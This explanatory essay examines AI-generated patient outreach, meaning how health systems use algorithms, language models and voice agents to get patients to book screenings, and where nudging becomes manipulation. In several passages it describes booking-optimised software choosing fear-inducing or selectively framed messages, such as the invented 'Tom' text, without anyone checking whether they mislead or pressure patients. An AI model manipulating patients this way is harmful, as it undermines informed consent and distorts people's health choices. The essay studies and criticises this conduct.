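# Where legitimate health nudging ends in AI-generated patient outreach

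## How AI patient outreach works

Patient outreach is contact that a health organisation starts to get a patient to take up care. For example, a clinic texts a woman whose mammogram is two years late, an insurer writes to members who have missed a vaccination, a pharmacy calls about medication a patient never collected, or a hospital contacts a patient about a follow-up scan that was never booked. Some people miss care because they forget, can't get through on the phone, or expect the preparation to be unpleasant. Others have thought about the care and would rather not have it. Outreach goes to all of them, often in the same words. Health systems, insurers and their contractors now use AI to choose who gets a message, to assemble or write it, and to hold any phone conversation that follows.

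Screening means testing people who have no symptoms to find a disease or its precursors early. Uptake is the share of invited people who complete the screening, vaccination or treatment. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge in their 2008 book *Nudge* as any aspect of how a choice is set up that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. A text message with a booking link fits this definition, unlike a fine for non-attendance.

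People in the industry use "nudge" more loosely. The Decision Lab's *Behavioral Phenotypes*, a consultancy's overview of the field, lists the company Wellth as an example of personalised nudging. Wellth gives patients a monthly credit and takes back two dollars for each daily check-in they miss, which is a small financial incentive. Even Thaler and Sunstein's definition does not require a nudge to be honest, so calling a message a nudge does not make it acceptable.

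### One patient's path through a campaign

Ellen, an invented patient, is 58 and has never had a colonoscopy. In this exam, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera and can find cancer and remove growths that might become cancer.

Ellen enters the campaign because a search of health records turns up her name. The search usually follows a fixed rule. *Electronic Health Record-Embedded Automated Patient Outreach*, by Liang, Jammali and colleagues, describes an ordinary campaign of this kind at MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio. One of its rules picked out adults whose doctor had ordered a stool test 14, 28 or 60 days earlier and who had not returned it. Managers set the rule, the wording and the number of messages. In *Chatbot Outreach in Value-Based Preventive Care*, Chacko, Jia and colleagues describe a campaign at Northwell Health in New York where insurers identified the patients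 with "care gaps", meaning recommended services with no record of completion. National quality measures defined what counted as a gap. AI can add a prediction of who is most likely to be ill. By the time Ellen gets a message, an insurer or a committee may have classed her missing colonoscopy as a gap to close, even though she may not have decided whether to have one.

Then someone, or some software, picks the channel and the time. MetroHealth used whichever channel the patient preferred, tried up to three times, and let people opt out after the first message. A newer arrangement links Epic, a large supplier of health record software, with the call-centre company Talkdesk. HIT Consultant reports that Epic's software sends a portal message, text or email first, and if the patient does not respond, Talkdesk can place a call and route it to an AI agent or a member of staff. Learning algorithms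 can also take over the scheduling. *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* describes systems that adjust the type, timing and channel of messages from feedback, and models that use replies such as "maybe later" to estimate how ready a person is to act. This looks like logistics, but a fifth reminder presses harder than a first, and a ringing phone is harder to ignore than an email. At Northwell, phone calls mostly closed more gaps than chatbot texts did. (Staff assigned the methods according to capacity and not at random, so the comparison is a loose one.)

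The choice of technique comes next. Ellen's message might address the cost, tell her that most people her age have had the test, or describe what happens to people who skip it. Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, used four techniques in messages about exercise. One template listed the benefits of a 30-minute walk, and another warned that skipping it raised the risk of weight gain, poor sleep and heart problems. A third told the reader that others in the group were meeting their goals, and the last asked the reader to reflect on their progress so far. A psychologist can choose one technique for everybody. A bandit algorithm, which tries several options and shifts towards those with better results, can choose for each person, and a language model can choose as it writes. In the last two cases, the software may use fear in Ellen's message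 without anyone having considered whether it is appropriate for her.

The wording may come from a communications team, a library of stock paragraphs or a language model. Ellen then replies or phones to ask whether she really needs this. In an older campaign, a nurse or clerk would have handled her question. Now an AI agent can answer it, which gives influence over her to the people who wrote the agent's permitted answers and its instructions for responding to hesitant patients.

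If the patient agrees, the agent may be able to book the appointment in the same call. A patient who keeps forgetting to book then no longer has to remember to do it later, while one who is unsure has less time between feeling persuaded and being committed.

Follow-up covers reminders before the appointment, further attempts if Ellen did not book, and recording what happened, which a learning system then uses to choose its next messages. The people who decide what to record as success have considerable power here, because the figures are easy to read in flattering ways. MetroHealth sent 46,261 messages to 19,537 patients. For the same campaigns, Liang and colleagues counted 23.4% of the messages as successful, but outreach to 55.4% of the patients as successful. The share of successful messages ranged from 3.2% for immunisations to 35.2% for overdue blood tests. There was no comparison group,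 so nobody can tell how many of these patients would have turned up anyway.

### Three designs

The systems that produce the messages fall into three designs, which differ mainly in how much of the text a responsible person can read before a patient does.

The most controlled design assembles messages from pre-approved parts. In *Feasibility of a Reinforcement Learning–Enabled Digital Health Intervention to Promote Mammograms*, Bucher, Blazek and West (2022) describe a system that their employer, Lirio, ran for a Catholic health system in the American Midwest. Staff wrote a library of subject lines, paragraphs and pictures, each aimed at a barrier such as low perceived risk or fear of a diagnosis. An algorithm then combined these parts, favouring those that made a given woman more likely to open the email, click, book and attend. There were 468 possible combinations. Between 2020 and 2022,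 the system emailed 139,164 women who were overdue for a mammogram, up to 40 times each, under the health system's name. About 22% attended a mammogram and 10.5% unsubscribed, but there was no control group.

A careful reviewer could read all 468 emails in a few days but would miss how the algorithm uses them. Even if each paragraph is fine by itself, the algorithm may learn to send the most alarming one, week after week, to the women who respond to alarm.

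In the second design, a language model writes a message for each person, and the message can go out without anyone reading it first. In a four-week study by Hofer and colleagues, 54 people, mostly university students, received daily exercise messages that came at random from five systems. Some systems used fixed templates, and others used a language model that adapted the text to what the participant had just typed. Participants rated the language-model messages as clearly more helpful. Adding a bandit algorithm to pick the technique made no difference to the ratings, but it did affect which techniques were used. The language model relied heavily on one technique when it made the choice, while the bandit kept trying all four. The study was small, covered only young adults and walking, and measured how helpful people found the messages, not what they did. Still, it shows how a persuasive slant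 can enter a campaign without anyone asking for it. A health system can approve the model's instructions and a sample of its messages, but this is weaker approval than reading every email.

The third design is live conversation by text or voice. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside fixed AI-written messages in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. Unlike a letter, a conversation can address the particular question that is stopping a patient. It can also continue after the patient has said no. Developers can limit the agent to approved answers. This restores some of the control of the first design, but the order of the answers and the tone still depend on how the conversation goes.

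### Three deployments in 2026

Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, uses AI only to select which patients to call. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) evaluated the programme, which began in 2019, in *Cancer Screening Outreach Guided by Machine Learning*. Each week a model scores about 450 patients who are overdue for colorectal screening and have had a recent blood count, using their age, sex and blood results. It flags about 11 of them. A nurse checks each flagged patient's chart and phones them. The nurse explains that the patient is due for a colonoscopy, that an "additional analysis" has found a higher than normal risk of several intestinal conditions, and that colonoscopy is the preferred test. If the patient asks, the nurse names the conditions, possibly including cancer. If the patient declines, the nurse offers an appointment with the patient's own doctor to discuss other options.

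Park and colleagues compared patients just above the cutoff score with patients just below it, who were nearly identical except that no nurse called them. Just below the cutoff, 2.8% had a colonoscopy within three months and 5.9% within six. The programme raised these rates by 6.0 and 6.9 percentage points, a large relative effect that still left most flagged patients without a colonoscopy. An earlier paper on the programme, *Collaboration to Improve Colorectal Cancer Screening Using Machine Learning* (Underberger, Boell and colleagues, 2022), found that 68.1% of flagged patients had a colonoscopy scheduled. In the later study, 11.2% of flagged patients had completed one within three months. The two figures cover different periods, so they give only a rough measure of the gap between scheduling a colonoscopy and completing one, but the gap is clearly large.

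Park and colleagues also found that deaths from any cause within two years fell by 6.2 percentage points at the cutoff, from 14.3%. This result is doubtful because the fall is almost as big as the rise in colonoscopies, which would mean that nearly every extra examination saved a life, yet only about 3 in 100 of the examinations just below the cutoff found cancer. The study also left out flagged patients whom the nurse's chart check had found to be dead, in hospital or on chemotherapy, but nobody made the same check on the unflagged patients. That would lower the death rate on the flagged side regardless of any effect of screening.

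The nurse's statement about risk is well supported. Among patients who had a colonoscopy, 6.4% of those flagged had cancer, compared with 0.8% of the rest. But Geisinger set the cutoff partly by how many calls its nurses could make and how many colonoscopies it could perform. A patient slightly below the cutoff has a similar risk but isn't told about it.

Atlantic Health, based in New Jersey, uses an AI agent from the company Artera to phone patients a week before a booked colonoscopy. The agent confirms the appointment, encourages patients to read the preparation instructions and answers questions from a set of more than 80 that the health system has approved. According to Atlantic Health (2026), in the first 30 days 43% of the patients it called answered and confirmed their identity, 39% confirmed that they would attend, and 7% asked about the procedure. *How AI clears the way for colonoscopy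 screening*, a later account by Justice for the American Medical Association, puts the share who asked questions at 18%. All of these figures come from the health system itself. Atlantic Health ran the calls alongside a control group and says that cancellations fell, but it has given no number for that or for completed colonoscopies. Artera says it supports two billion patient communications a year across more than 1,000 organisations.

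These calls are about the easiest case for legitimate influence, since the patient has already chosen the procedure and mostly needs help preparing for it. Justice reports that staff read the conversations to find questions they had not foreseen, such as whether patients can keep their dentures in. An agent that calls people who have not yet chosen a procedure has a different job, even if it uses the same voice and software.

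Amazon's agents work at the booking step. In November 2026 the company expanded Amazon Connect Health, its service for health systems' phone lines, to let AI agents manage appointments, handle prescription requests, reset passwords and answer general questions. Callers prove their identity once and can then switch tasks, interrupt, or pick up an unfinished request in a later call (Pennic, 2026, *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*). Amazon says the service saves UC San Diego Health about a minute on a four-minute call, or some 630 staff hours a week, and that the agents give no clinical advice (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). This is not outreach as such, because the patient places the call. Moving to outreach would be a short step, though, because AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has published a sample design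 in which similar agents call patients to schedule appointments and give reminders.

### Two messages

Suppose Ellen has meant to book her colonoscopy since the spring but keeps forgetting. She gets a text with three open appointments and a link. She books one and is glad to have that done.

Tom is also 58 and overdue. He has read the leaflet, dislikes the idea of the preparation, worries about the small risk of injury, and has not made up his mind. Patients with similar records book more often after an alarming message, so the software texts him that people who put this off die of cancers a doctor could have caught, and that he should book tonight. He lies awake for an hour and then books.

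The campaign's managers see two bookings, and a contractor paid by the booking would earn the same from each. Neither message removed an option or changed a price, so both can count as nudges under Thaler and Sunstein's definition. Everything Tom read may have been true, and the colonoscopy may benefit him. Did the second message wrong him, and if so, how?

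## What separates a nudge from manipulation

Nobody forced Tom to book or reasoned with him about it. Philosophers usually place manipulation between coercion and rational persuasion. Many other influences also fall there, such as a friendly tone of voice or a well-chosen photograph, so a useful account of manipulation has to identify the influences that wrong a person and explain how.

Harm can't be the whole explanation, because Tom may be better off for having booked. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms. People who agree that a nudge benefits its target still argue about whether it manipulates. The main accounts are based instead on how an influence works, or on the attitude of whoever is behind it.

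### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

The common definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it covers only influence that changes behaviour without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. Almost nothing in ordinary life meets that standard. A guilt trip works because its target thinks about it, and Tom thought about his message for an hour. If the definition instead covers any non-rational influence, it includes graphic smoking warnings and the suit someone wears to an interview. One can allow that emotions sometimes count as reasons, since fear is a sensible response to a real risk of cancer, but that still leaves the original question of which appeals to fear are manipulative.

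The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a better version, in which the manipulator uses the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it, and interferes so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This fits Tom, who may have good reason to have a colonoscopy but booked it to end a bad night. Noggle objects that accounts of this kind don't settle which reasons count, since "reasons" can mean many things. This matters in outreach because a screening committee's reasons can differ from Tom's.

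Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treated manipulation as a kind of trickery that includes much more than lying. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. The classic case is Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

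On this account, a sender can manipulate without writing anything false. Suppose Tom's text made him far more frightened than his risk warrants, or fixed his attention so firmly on cancer deaths that he stopped thinking about the injury risk he had been weighing. Either would be a trick in Noggle's sense if the sender intended it. Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether a state is faulty. Noggle used the influencer's own, so a manipulator tries to produce a state that he himself regards as faulty. Others use an objective standard. Health campaigns attract sincere people, so a communications manager could plausibly believe that everyone ought to be terrified of bowel cancer. If she tried to terrify Tom, she would be manipulating him by the objective standard, but by Noggle's 1996 standard she would only be misjudging how frightened he should be.

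The philosopher Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, attacks the trickery account with cases in which nobody tries to put a faulty idea or feeling into anyone's head. Mark tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked. She may believe and feel exactly what she should. Nagging is a duller example and a more relevant one. By the thirtieth email from Lirio's system, a woman probably has no false beliefs about mammograms. She may just want the emails to stop. (She could also unsubscribe, which makes this pressure weaker than a relative's.)

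Cases like these suggest that manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King took this view in their 1986 book on informed consent, which Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. An outreach agent that tells patients "Dr Shah is really hoping you'll book this" makes refusing awkward in the same way, in thousands of calls that Dr Shah never hears. Pressure doesn't explain every case of manipulation either, since misdirection puts no pressure on anyone. Most writers who take this view claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

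Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers the cases but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) proposes that both involve a mistake. Trickery gives a person a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention. Manipulative pressure works when the person acts akratically, meaning against their own better judgement. If Tom had concluded that he should talk to his doctor first, but booked at midnight because he couldn't stand the dread, he made this second kind of mistake.

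It is not clear that all pressure works this way. A patient who takes the drug to keep the goodwill of the only doctor in town may have sensibly judged that the goodwill is worth it. In that case she has made no mistake, yet the doctor still seems to have done something wrong. Shlomo Cohen, Noggle's main current opponent, thinks no definition will work. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree, marked by a cluster of features such as exploiting vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and operating a person like a mechanism. He also thinks it isn't typically bad, because people often smooth over one another's insecurities in ways he counts as manipulation. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies (2026) announced a journal debate between the two men, with commentaries from four more philosophers due in March 2027. Health systems therefore have no settled definition to copy into their policies.

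### Hidden influence

Tom could see every word of his message, but not why software had picked it for him. That matters under the definition in *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), which treats manipulation as hidden influence. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The manipulator finds and exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. The paper argues that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation because people who know that someone is trying to get them to do something can weigh that fact with their other considerations, and the decision remains theirs. If they don't know, the decision is partly someone else's.

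The definition also separates manipulation neatly from coercion, because a robber wants the victim to notice the gun.

But much manipulation is done openly. Klenk (2021) gives examples in *(Online) manipulation*. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He can manipulate her this way even if she knows exactly what he is doing. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She fully understands the targeting but still starts to doubt her plans.

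Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, an attempt that the target sees through was never manipulation. Whether the sender manipulated anyone would then depend on how alert the patient was or on luck. Patients who could have spotted the trick would share the blame, and the natural remedy would be to train patients in vigilance rather than ask anything of the people who write the messages. A defender could reply that manipulation requires only an attempt to hide, but Susser and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it.

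This objection is especially strong in outreach. A health system that adopted the hidden-influence definition could add "we chose this wording because it gets people to book" under Tom's text and declare the problem solved, but Tom would be just as frightened. Hiding works better as a sign of manipulation than as its definition, since people who have a good reason to offer seldom need to hide how they offer it.

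### Carelessness about reasons

In Klenk's own definition, a sender acts manipulatively when two things are true:

- The sender aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
- The sender disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons they have to do, think or feel it.

The most important word in the definition is "reveals". A manager can correctly believe that Tom has good reason to have a colonoscopy and still meet the definition of manipulation. She does so if she picked the alarming text because it fills appointments and would have picked it whether or not it showed him that reason.

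Under this definition, the cases that are difficult for the other accounts all count as manipulation. In the father's guilt trip, the baby advertisements and Mark's threat, nobody chose the method for what it would show the target. Klenk also counts a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it, because she gave voters real reasons only because reasons happened to work on them.

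The drawback of Klenk's definition is its breadth. Parents of small children often do whatever gets the coat on, and Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible. He doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, so his definition can't settle on its own whether anyone wronged Tom. Ellen's text is also a difficult case. If the managers offered her three appointments and a link purely because that format produced the most bookings, they were careless in Klenk's sense, even though the text only helped her. One could answer that a reminder has little to reveal to someone who has already made up her mind. Even so, the definition is more useful for identifying a worrying attitude than for identifying a bad message.

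Klenk's test is especially useful for AI because it requires no intention to deceive, harm or lead anyone astray. Noggle's 1996 account is harder to apply because it depends on what the influencer thinks a proper belief or emotion would be, and it is far from clear that a scheduling algorithm thinks anything about this. Suppose a bandit algorithm chooses among message templates, and its reward rises whenever a patient books. The reward does not depend on whether the winning template showed the patient a reason, so disregard for reasons is built in unless somebody adds a rule to prevent it.

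The other half of the definition, aiming at a behaviour, is harder to apply to software because a program may not aim at anything, though the company that set the reward certainly does. Klenk (2022) argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that technology can manipulate people even if it has no intentions. Noggle sets out the alternatives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One is to insist on intent and conclude that software never manipulates, which many people will find hard to accept. The others are to say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or to trace the manipulation back to designers who took too little care to keep such methods out.

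Tracing it to the designers is the most practical choice for a health system because doing so identifies someone who could have acted differently. It also allows mixed verdicts. Lirio's staff thought about what each paragraph would show the reader, while the algorithm combined the paragraphs based only on how women responded.

### Nudges that leave people free

In *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), Yashar Saghai argues that a nudge must keep the person's options and be easy to resist. A commentary on the paper, *Thinking harder about nudges*, presents him as a friendly critic who wants to show that a nudge can use people's psychology without making them less free. For Saghai, a nudge is easy to resist when the person can notice the push, can hold back from the response it triggers, and isn't in circumstances that make either of these difficult. This adds the person's state of mind at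 the moment of choosing to Thaler and Sunstein's definition, which is mostly about options and costs.

Ellen's text passes easily. Tom's text also leaves his options unchanged, and he can easily tell that the sender wants him to book. But it raises the fear of death and tells him to act tonight, which makes it hard to wait until next week to decide. How hard is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between Tom and a calmer patient who reads the same message.

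De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish between whether people can see a nudge and whether they can easily resist it. A patient may not notice that a booking page lists the emptiest clinic first, and still easily pick the one near her home. A fifth phone call can wear her down even though it is completely visible.

Visibility matters for other reasons, and Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, built it into a two-by-two table. They ask whether a nudge works by prompting reflection or by changing behaviour automatically, with little thought. They also ask whether it is transparent, meaning that the person can reasonably work out what it is for and how it works. These invented outreach messages show the four combinations:

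| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reflection | "You asked us to remind you to decide about screening. Here are the benefits and risks. Reply YES, NO or LATER." | "Screening cuts your risk of dying of bowel cancer by a third." The sender omits the actual numbers because they sound smaller. |
| Works automatically | "We've set aside Tuesday at 10 for you. Reply CANCEL if you don't want it." | An outreach agent phones in a voice whose pace and accent match the patient's, because matched calls produce more bookings. |

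Hansen and Jespersen worry mainly about the right-hand column. The message about cutting risk by a third is the most instructive of the four because it shows that a message can make people think without respecting their thinking. The patient reflects carefully on a figure that someone chose to sway their judgment.

Tom's text is hard to classify. Its purpose is obvious, but how the software selected it is not, so the answer depends on whether one classifies the message alone or together with the process that chose it. When a learning system chooses the message, the process has to be included. The table also doesn't account for pressure. The fifth phone call is transparent, so it falls in the more respectable column even though it pressures the patient.

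Writers on health care also seem to favor reflection. *Ethical Dimensions of Healthcare Nudges*, a review by Shang, Xiong and colleagues of 23 papers from 2013 to 2023, found wider support for nudges that help people deliberate than for covert defaults. Concerns about autonomy appeared in 22 of the papers, but concerns about consent and transparency appeared in only four. That is surprisingly few, since much of the philosophical argument depends on what people can see.

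### Do nudges exploit flaws in patients' thinking?

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, made one of the best-known arguments against nudging. Applied to patients, it goes roughly like this:

1. People's decisions go wrong in predictable ways. For example, there is some evidence that patients choose an operation more often if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die.
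2. Many nudges work by triggering these tendencies and give the patient nothing to consider.
3. A patient whom somebody steers in this way has less control over how they weigh the options, even if every option stays open.
4. Reducing people's control over their own deliberation wrongs them unless something justifies it, and a benefit to their health isn't enough by itself.
5. So many nudges wrong patients, including patients whom they help.

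The argument doesn't apply to plain information, and probably not to simple reminders either. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) finds it odd that nudgers try to correct flawed deliberation with the same mental mechanisms that made it flawed. They also need some standard for calling a choice flawed. Thaler and Sunstein use the person's own preferences, purified of error, but behavioural economists have found that people don't have a single stable ranking of their options. This is a bigger problem for Tom's text than for Ellen's, because she had already decided, while he had no settled preference to help him act on.

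Defenders of nudging reply that information has to be presented in some way. A surgeon has to give the survival rate, the death rate, or both, and if she gives both, one comes first. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answers with the story of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for deliberately bumping the rival off the train.

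The reply does show a narrower point, that nobody can demand a presentation with no effect at all. A surgeon who gives both figures, in an order she didn't choose for its influence, has done about as much as anyone could ask. Outreach is less necessary than the surgeon's answer. Her patient needs one, while Tom hadn't asked anyone anything. The health system chose to contact him and to let software test whether frightening messages worked better than calm ones.

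The philosopher Neil Levy disputes the claim that nudges give people nothing to consider. He thinks effective nudges usually work by giving reasons, whether or not people consciously notice them, and that in most cases they bypass reasoning no more than a philosophical argument does. For example, a pre-booked appointment suggests that people who know about screening think this patient should have it. Accepting that suggestion can be as sensible as taking a knowledgeable friend's advice. Some psychologists also question the view of human thought behind the first premise. *Nudges for people who think* (Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell, 2025) calls it naive to treat people as "cognitive misers" who think as little as they can. It explains the success or failure of nudges partly by how well the designer's understanding of the situation matches the person's.

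If Levy is right, what a nudge suggests can be true or false. The pre-booked slot gives Tom a good reason to come if a clinician considered patients like him and thought they should. If a manager pre-booked everyone because empty slots cost money, the appointment implies the same recommendation, but no clinical judgement supports it. Software that learns from bookings makes this problem worse. "Recommended for you" sounds like a clinical judgement, but the software may use the phrase only because it led more men in their fifties to book.

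Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that nudged people can reason well, but warns that designers can then rely on them to guide themselves towards the designers' own ends. So Levy's reply defeats the second premise as a claim about nudges in general, but someone still has to check whether the reason a particular nudge seems to give is a real one.

Other philosophers question whether manipulation wrongs people by reducing their control. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation has little to do with autonomy because it depends on people making their own choices. She adds that much of it is benign, as in courtship. The usual reply is that people with false beliefs about their situation do lose some control, because they are less able to get what they have decided they want. Nudging in the clinic also raises a concern about patients' consent. In *Doctors,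 Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, Ploug and Holm argue that three common ways of combining nudges with informed consent fail to protect autonomy.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers a reason to object to manipulation that applies even for people who care only about welfare. Manipulators replace the choice of the person whose life is affected with their own, and they probably lack information that the person has. For example, a screening committee knows how often colonoscopies cause injuries, but only the patient knows how much he dreads the preparation and what he would give up to avoid it.

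### When helping and manipulating need the same tools

*Optimization of What?* (Sax, 2021) applies a definition of manipulation to popular commercial health apps such as Headspace, MyFitnessPal and Fitbit. Under this definition, manipulation must be intentional, and the manipulator must not announce it. It must serve the manipulator's ends and either disregard the person's true interests or consider them only because doing so is useful. It must also target known or guessed characteristics that the manipulator can exploit. Unlike Susser and colleagues, Sax argues that manipulation can still work on someone who discovers it. He imagines a user who once worked in Headspace's data science department and knows all about its methods, and he doubts that this knowledge would make her immune.

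The apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising, purchases or data, and more active users bring in more from each. Their makers therefore have a strong incentive to constantly test what keeps people engaged. Sax couldn't observe this testing directly, so for Headspace, a meditation app, he relied largely on job advertisements, including a 2018 ad for an analyst to find "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". He acknowledges that this evidence suggests his conclusion but doesn't prove it.

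Sax's point that engagement is a poor measure of health needs less evidence. MyFitnessPal counts calories, and getting people with a history of eating disorders to use it as much as possible can be very bad for them. When an app run for engagement does make someone healthier, Sax calls this a by-product.

Sax's most useful point for outreach is that the conditions for helping people and for manipulating them largely overlap. An app has to detect that a user is insecure about her sleep before it can offer suitable support, and the same knowledge shows its makers how to manipulate her. Sax therefore looks at what the system optimises and whether it does so indiscriminately, since the data and techniques alone can't distinguish help from manipulation. A company could use the same profiles to decide whom *not* to prompt.

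Outreach has some advantages over these apps. A completed colonoscopy is much more closely tied to health than an hour of screen time is, and many of the people who run campaigns sincerely want patients to live longer. But Sax's definition doesn't count such sincere people as manipulators. He says that a parent who gets her daughter to stay in and do homework isn't manipulating her, because the parent cares about the girl's interests. By the same reasoning, a hospital that frightened Tom purely for his own good wouldn't be manipulating him. Noggle and Klenk both allow that people can manipulate others for their own good, and this seems right, because Tom doesn't learn how likely he is to have cancer from the fact that the sender means well.

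### Four questions to ask of a message

All of these definitions have counterexamples, but a health system doesn't need a perfect one. The philosopher Anne Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying what bothers people about an influence and asking whether it is a problem. Four questions cover most of the features that these definitions identify.

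1. Is the picture true and complete enough? This covers the overall impression as well as the sentences. It includes the emotion a message provokes, what it leaves out, and anything the format implies, such as a doctor's recommendation.
2. Would the influence survive being seen? The patient should be able to learn how the message works and why they received it without feeling tricked. (How disclosure changes behaviour in practice is something for experiments to settle.)
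3. Is refusal easy? It has to be easy for this patient, in this state of mind, after this many contacts.
4. Whose interest selects the technique? Someone decided what result the sender or the software should increase. If a technique raised that result while showing patients no reason to act, would anybody stop using it?

The accounts disagree most when the answers are mixed. An outreach agent might phone a patient every day, give accurate figures and say openly that it is calling to get her to book. On Susser and colleagues' account this isn't manipulation, because nothing is hidden, but anyone who counts pressure as manipulation would object to the daily calls. A contractor might also send a balanced and accurate leaflet only because it won a test against a scarier one. Its readers lose nothing, and the leaflet isn't manipulative on the trickery account. On Klenk's account the contractor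 acted manipulatively, because it would have sent the scarier leaflet if that one had won. The leaflet's text wouldn't show this, so someone would have to find out how the contractor chose it.

Tom's text does badly on all four questions. It mentions deaths but omits the injury risk he was trying to weigh. He would probably resent learning why he got it. It urges him to act that night, while he is afraid, and the software selected it because it produces bookings. The message therefore wronged him, even if the colonoscopy saved his life.

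## Informed choice when the recommended option has harms

Ellen's booking text was harmless because she had already decided to have a colonoscopy. Suppose Tom gets the same text about a PSA test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer, which he has never considered. He needs much more information than the text contains before he agrees, because a raised result can lead to treatment he never needed, and treatment for prostate cancer can leave men incontinent or impotent. Nobody else can be confident that having the test is the right choice for him.

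A person makes an informed choice when they know enough about the benefits and harms and choose in line with their own values. *Questioning ‘Informed Choice’ in Medical Screening* (Gram, Jønsson and colleagues, 2023) splits this into three conditions: balanced information is available, the person can understand it, and the person can relate it to what they care about. A message that tries to bring about the choice must meet all three, whereas a reminder to someone who has already chosen can skip them.

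### Counting benefits and harms

A false positive is a test result that suggests disease in someone who doesn't have it. The person goes through more tests, and usually some worry, before a doctor rules the disease out. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the person. For example, a cancer may grow so slowly that it never causes symptoms, or the person may die of something else first. Doctors usually can't tell which cancers are like this, so they treat many that they could have left alone. A woman who has unnecessary surgery for such a cancer may mistakenly tell her friends that screening saved her life.

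The size of a benefit depends heavily on how the sender expresses it. Absolute risk is the chance that something happens to a person over a stated period. Relative risk is one group's risk divided by another's. The NordICC trial randomly assigned people aged 55 to 64 in Norway, Poland and Sweden either to an invitation to a single colonoscopy or to no screening. Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg (2026), in *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality*, report what had happened to 84,583 of them after 13 years. Per 10,000 people, the results were:

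| | Invited | Not invited | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed bowel cancer | 146 | 180 | 34 fewer | 0.81 |
| Died of bowel cancer | 41 | 47 | 6 fewer (may be chance) | 0.88 |
| Died of any cause | 1,630 | 1,634 | 4 fewer (may be chance) | 1.00 |

Dividing 146 by 180 gives 0.81, so a sender can truthfully write either that the invitation cut bowel cancer by 19% or that it prevented 34 cancers per 10,000 people invited, which is one for every 294. Most readers will find the 19% figure more impressive, so a system that learns from bookings may well end up using it more often.

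These figures also understate how much the examination helps someone who has it, because only 42% of those invited had it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* gives the investigators' estimate that, if everyone invited had attended, cancers would have fallen from 180 to 100 per 10,000 and deaths from bowel cancer from 47 to 33. Tom needs these estimates because he wants to know what happens if he goes, whereas a manager deciding whether to send invitations needs the earlier figures.

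The estimate for deaths is very uncertain. The relative risk is 0.70, but the data are compatible with anything from a 74% fall to a 25% rise. The invented message in the last section, that screening cuts the risk of dying of bowel cancer "by a third", is close to this estimate. It leaves out that the fall amounts to 14 people in 10,000 and may not be real.

Some researchers think the trial makes colonoscopy look worse than it is. *Effects of Screening Colonoscopy on Colorectal Cancer Mortality* argues that the 10-year results probably understated the effect on deaths because the follow-up was too short. After three more years, the estimated reduction in deaths among those invited had risen only from 10% to 12%, which doesn't settle whether the effect was understated. Deaths in the uninvited group were also about half what the investigators had expected, possibly because treatment has improved.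 If so, screening has fewer deaths left to prevent, and an outreach paragraph that was accurate when someone approved it can overstate the benefit a decade later.

None of these figures covers the harms of the examination itself, such as bleeding or bowel injury. Tom was trying to weigh those harms, so he would need numbers for them too.

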